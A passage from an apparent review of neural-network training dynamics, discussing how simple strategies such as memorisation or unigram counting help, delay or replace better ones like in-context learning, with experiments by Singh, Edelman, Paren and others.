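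The experiments tested the role of this pattern by suppressing it for part or all of training. Models that never developed the pattern did not acquire the grammatical abilities either, so those abilities depended on it. But briefly suppressing it produced a better model, which suggests that the pattern also competes with other useful things the model could be learning at the time.

This experiment intervenes on the simple solution itself, in a model trained on real text. Edelman and colleagues changed the data instead, which also changes the gradients for everything else. A comparable experiment on Markov chains would prevent a network from counting unigrams without changing its training sequences.

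### Strategies that share parts of a circuit

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) traced help and competition between solutions to different layers of one network. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character whose label the network had to predict. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third. The labels of the 12,800 classes never changed during training, so the network could solve the task in more than one way.

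One strategy is in-context learning, in which the network matches the third character to one of the first two and copies its label. The other relies mostly on memory, in that the network memorises which label belongs to each class, then finds that label in the context and copies it. Singh and colleagues told the two apart by swapping the labels of the first two characters at test time, which makes the strategies give opposite answers.

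Their two-layer transformer initially used in-context learning. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, and the memory strategy gradually took over. The second layer hardly changed during this switch, but the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous position and began attending to their own. The strategies therefore competed for the first-layer heads while sharing the second layer.

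Singh and colleagues tested the sharing by transplanting weights. They trained new networks on sequences whose labels changed every time, so that only in-context learning worked. Networks trained from scratch got stuck on a long plateau. Others learned quickly after Singh and colleagues gave them the second layer and output weights of a network that had ended up with the memory strategy, and froze those weights.

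The donor network had used in-context learning earlier in its training, which could have shaped the transplanted weights. To rule that out, Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with donors trained on data where only the memory strategy works. The transplant worked with weights taken after roughly 10 million to 32 million sequences, but not with weights taken earlier or later. The shared part has to be developed enough to be useful but not yet too specialised.

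They summarised the interaction in a small model with four vectors, a, b, c and d, whose correct values are a*, b*, c* and d*. The loss is

L = (‖a*⊗b*⊗c* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d*⊗b*⊗c* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖².

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. Both strategies need b and c, which represent the shared second layer. In-context learning also needs a, while the memory strategy also needs d. The last term penalises the network for having both a and d, which represents the competition in the first layer. The vector d has 160 entries and a has 20, so d takes longer to learn. In simulations, a grew first and then shrank back towards zero as d replaced it.

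The constant μ determines which strategy remains in the end. If μ is above zero, perfecting a still leaves some loss, which only a perfect d removes. If μ is zero, the faster strategy leaves no loss to reduce, so it stays.

Singh and colleagues used this to predict a change in the data that would make in-context learning last. In the original task, the context and the question usually had different drawings of the same character, which made matching imperfect. When they used the same drawing for both, in-context learning persisted in the small transformer and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

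Here the slower strategy helped the faster one appear. It is less clear whether the faster one delayed the slower one. The loss on tests of the memory strategy briefly rose as in-context learning formed, in both the small model and the transformer, which suggests some interference.

### What decides the outcome?

A simple solution can help when it shares parts with the better one, and this is the best-tested condition for help. The transplants show it directly in a transformer, and the staircase comparison shows it by adding easier terms to the target. The benefit of training on several tasks at once, described earlier, is consistent with this. For Markov chains, unigram counting may share too little with bigram counting to help, but this remains a conjecture because no one has reported a transplant from a network on its unigram plateau.

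Whether a simple solution delays a better one or replaces it seems to depend on the remaining gain, meaning how much further the better solution can reduce the loss. Singh and colleagues changed the remaining gain and reversed the outcome, although their use of identical drawings also made matching easier to learn. The 2020 image classifier results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. The delay may also lengthen steadily as the remaining gain shrinks, but for transformers this is only a conjecture. In the graded series of Markov chains, the remaining gain and the unigram signal changed together, so their effects cannot be separated.

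It should also matter whether the data contain cases on which the simple solution fails. In Ye and colleagues' theory, these cases suppress the simple solution, but they did not vary the number of these cases separately. They instead removed the cases that the better solution could not handle. Paren's results show that including cases on which the simple solution fails is not enough when the better solution is very hard to learn.

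Gangavarapu and colleagues come closer to testing this condition in language models. They trained a small model briefly, tracked its loss on each example, and repeated the examples with persistently high loss when fine-tuning larger models on mathematical reasoning. Accuracy rose by up to 18% in relative terms. The high-loss examples are presumably the ones that simple features don't solve, but the gain could also come from extra practice on difficult problems.

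Only a long enough training run can show whether a simple solution delays a better one or replaces it. On a single 18-bit parity with 80,000 examples, Paren's transformer was still at chance accuracy (0.50) after 10,000 updates, but it had learned the task perfectly in runs of 100,000. Stopping at 10,000 would have made it look unable to learn the task. Similarly, if Edelman and colleagues had stopped their three-token run halfway, their transformer would have seemed to have settled on unigrams permanently.
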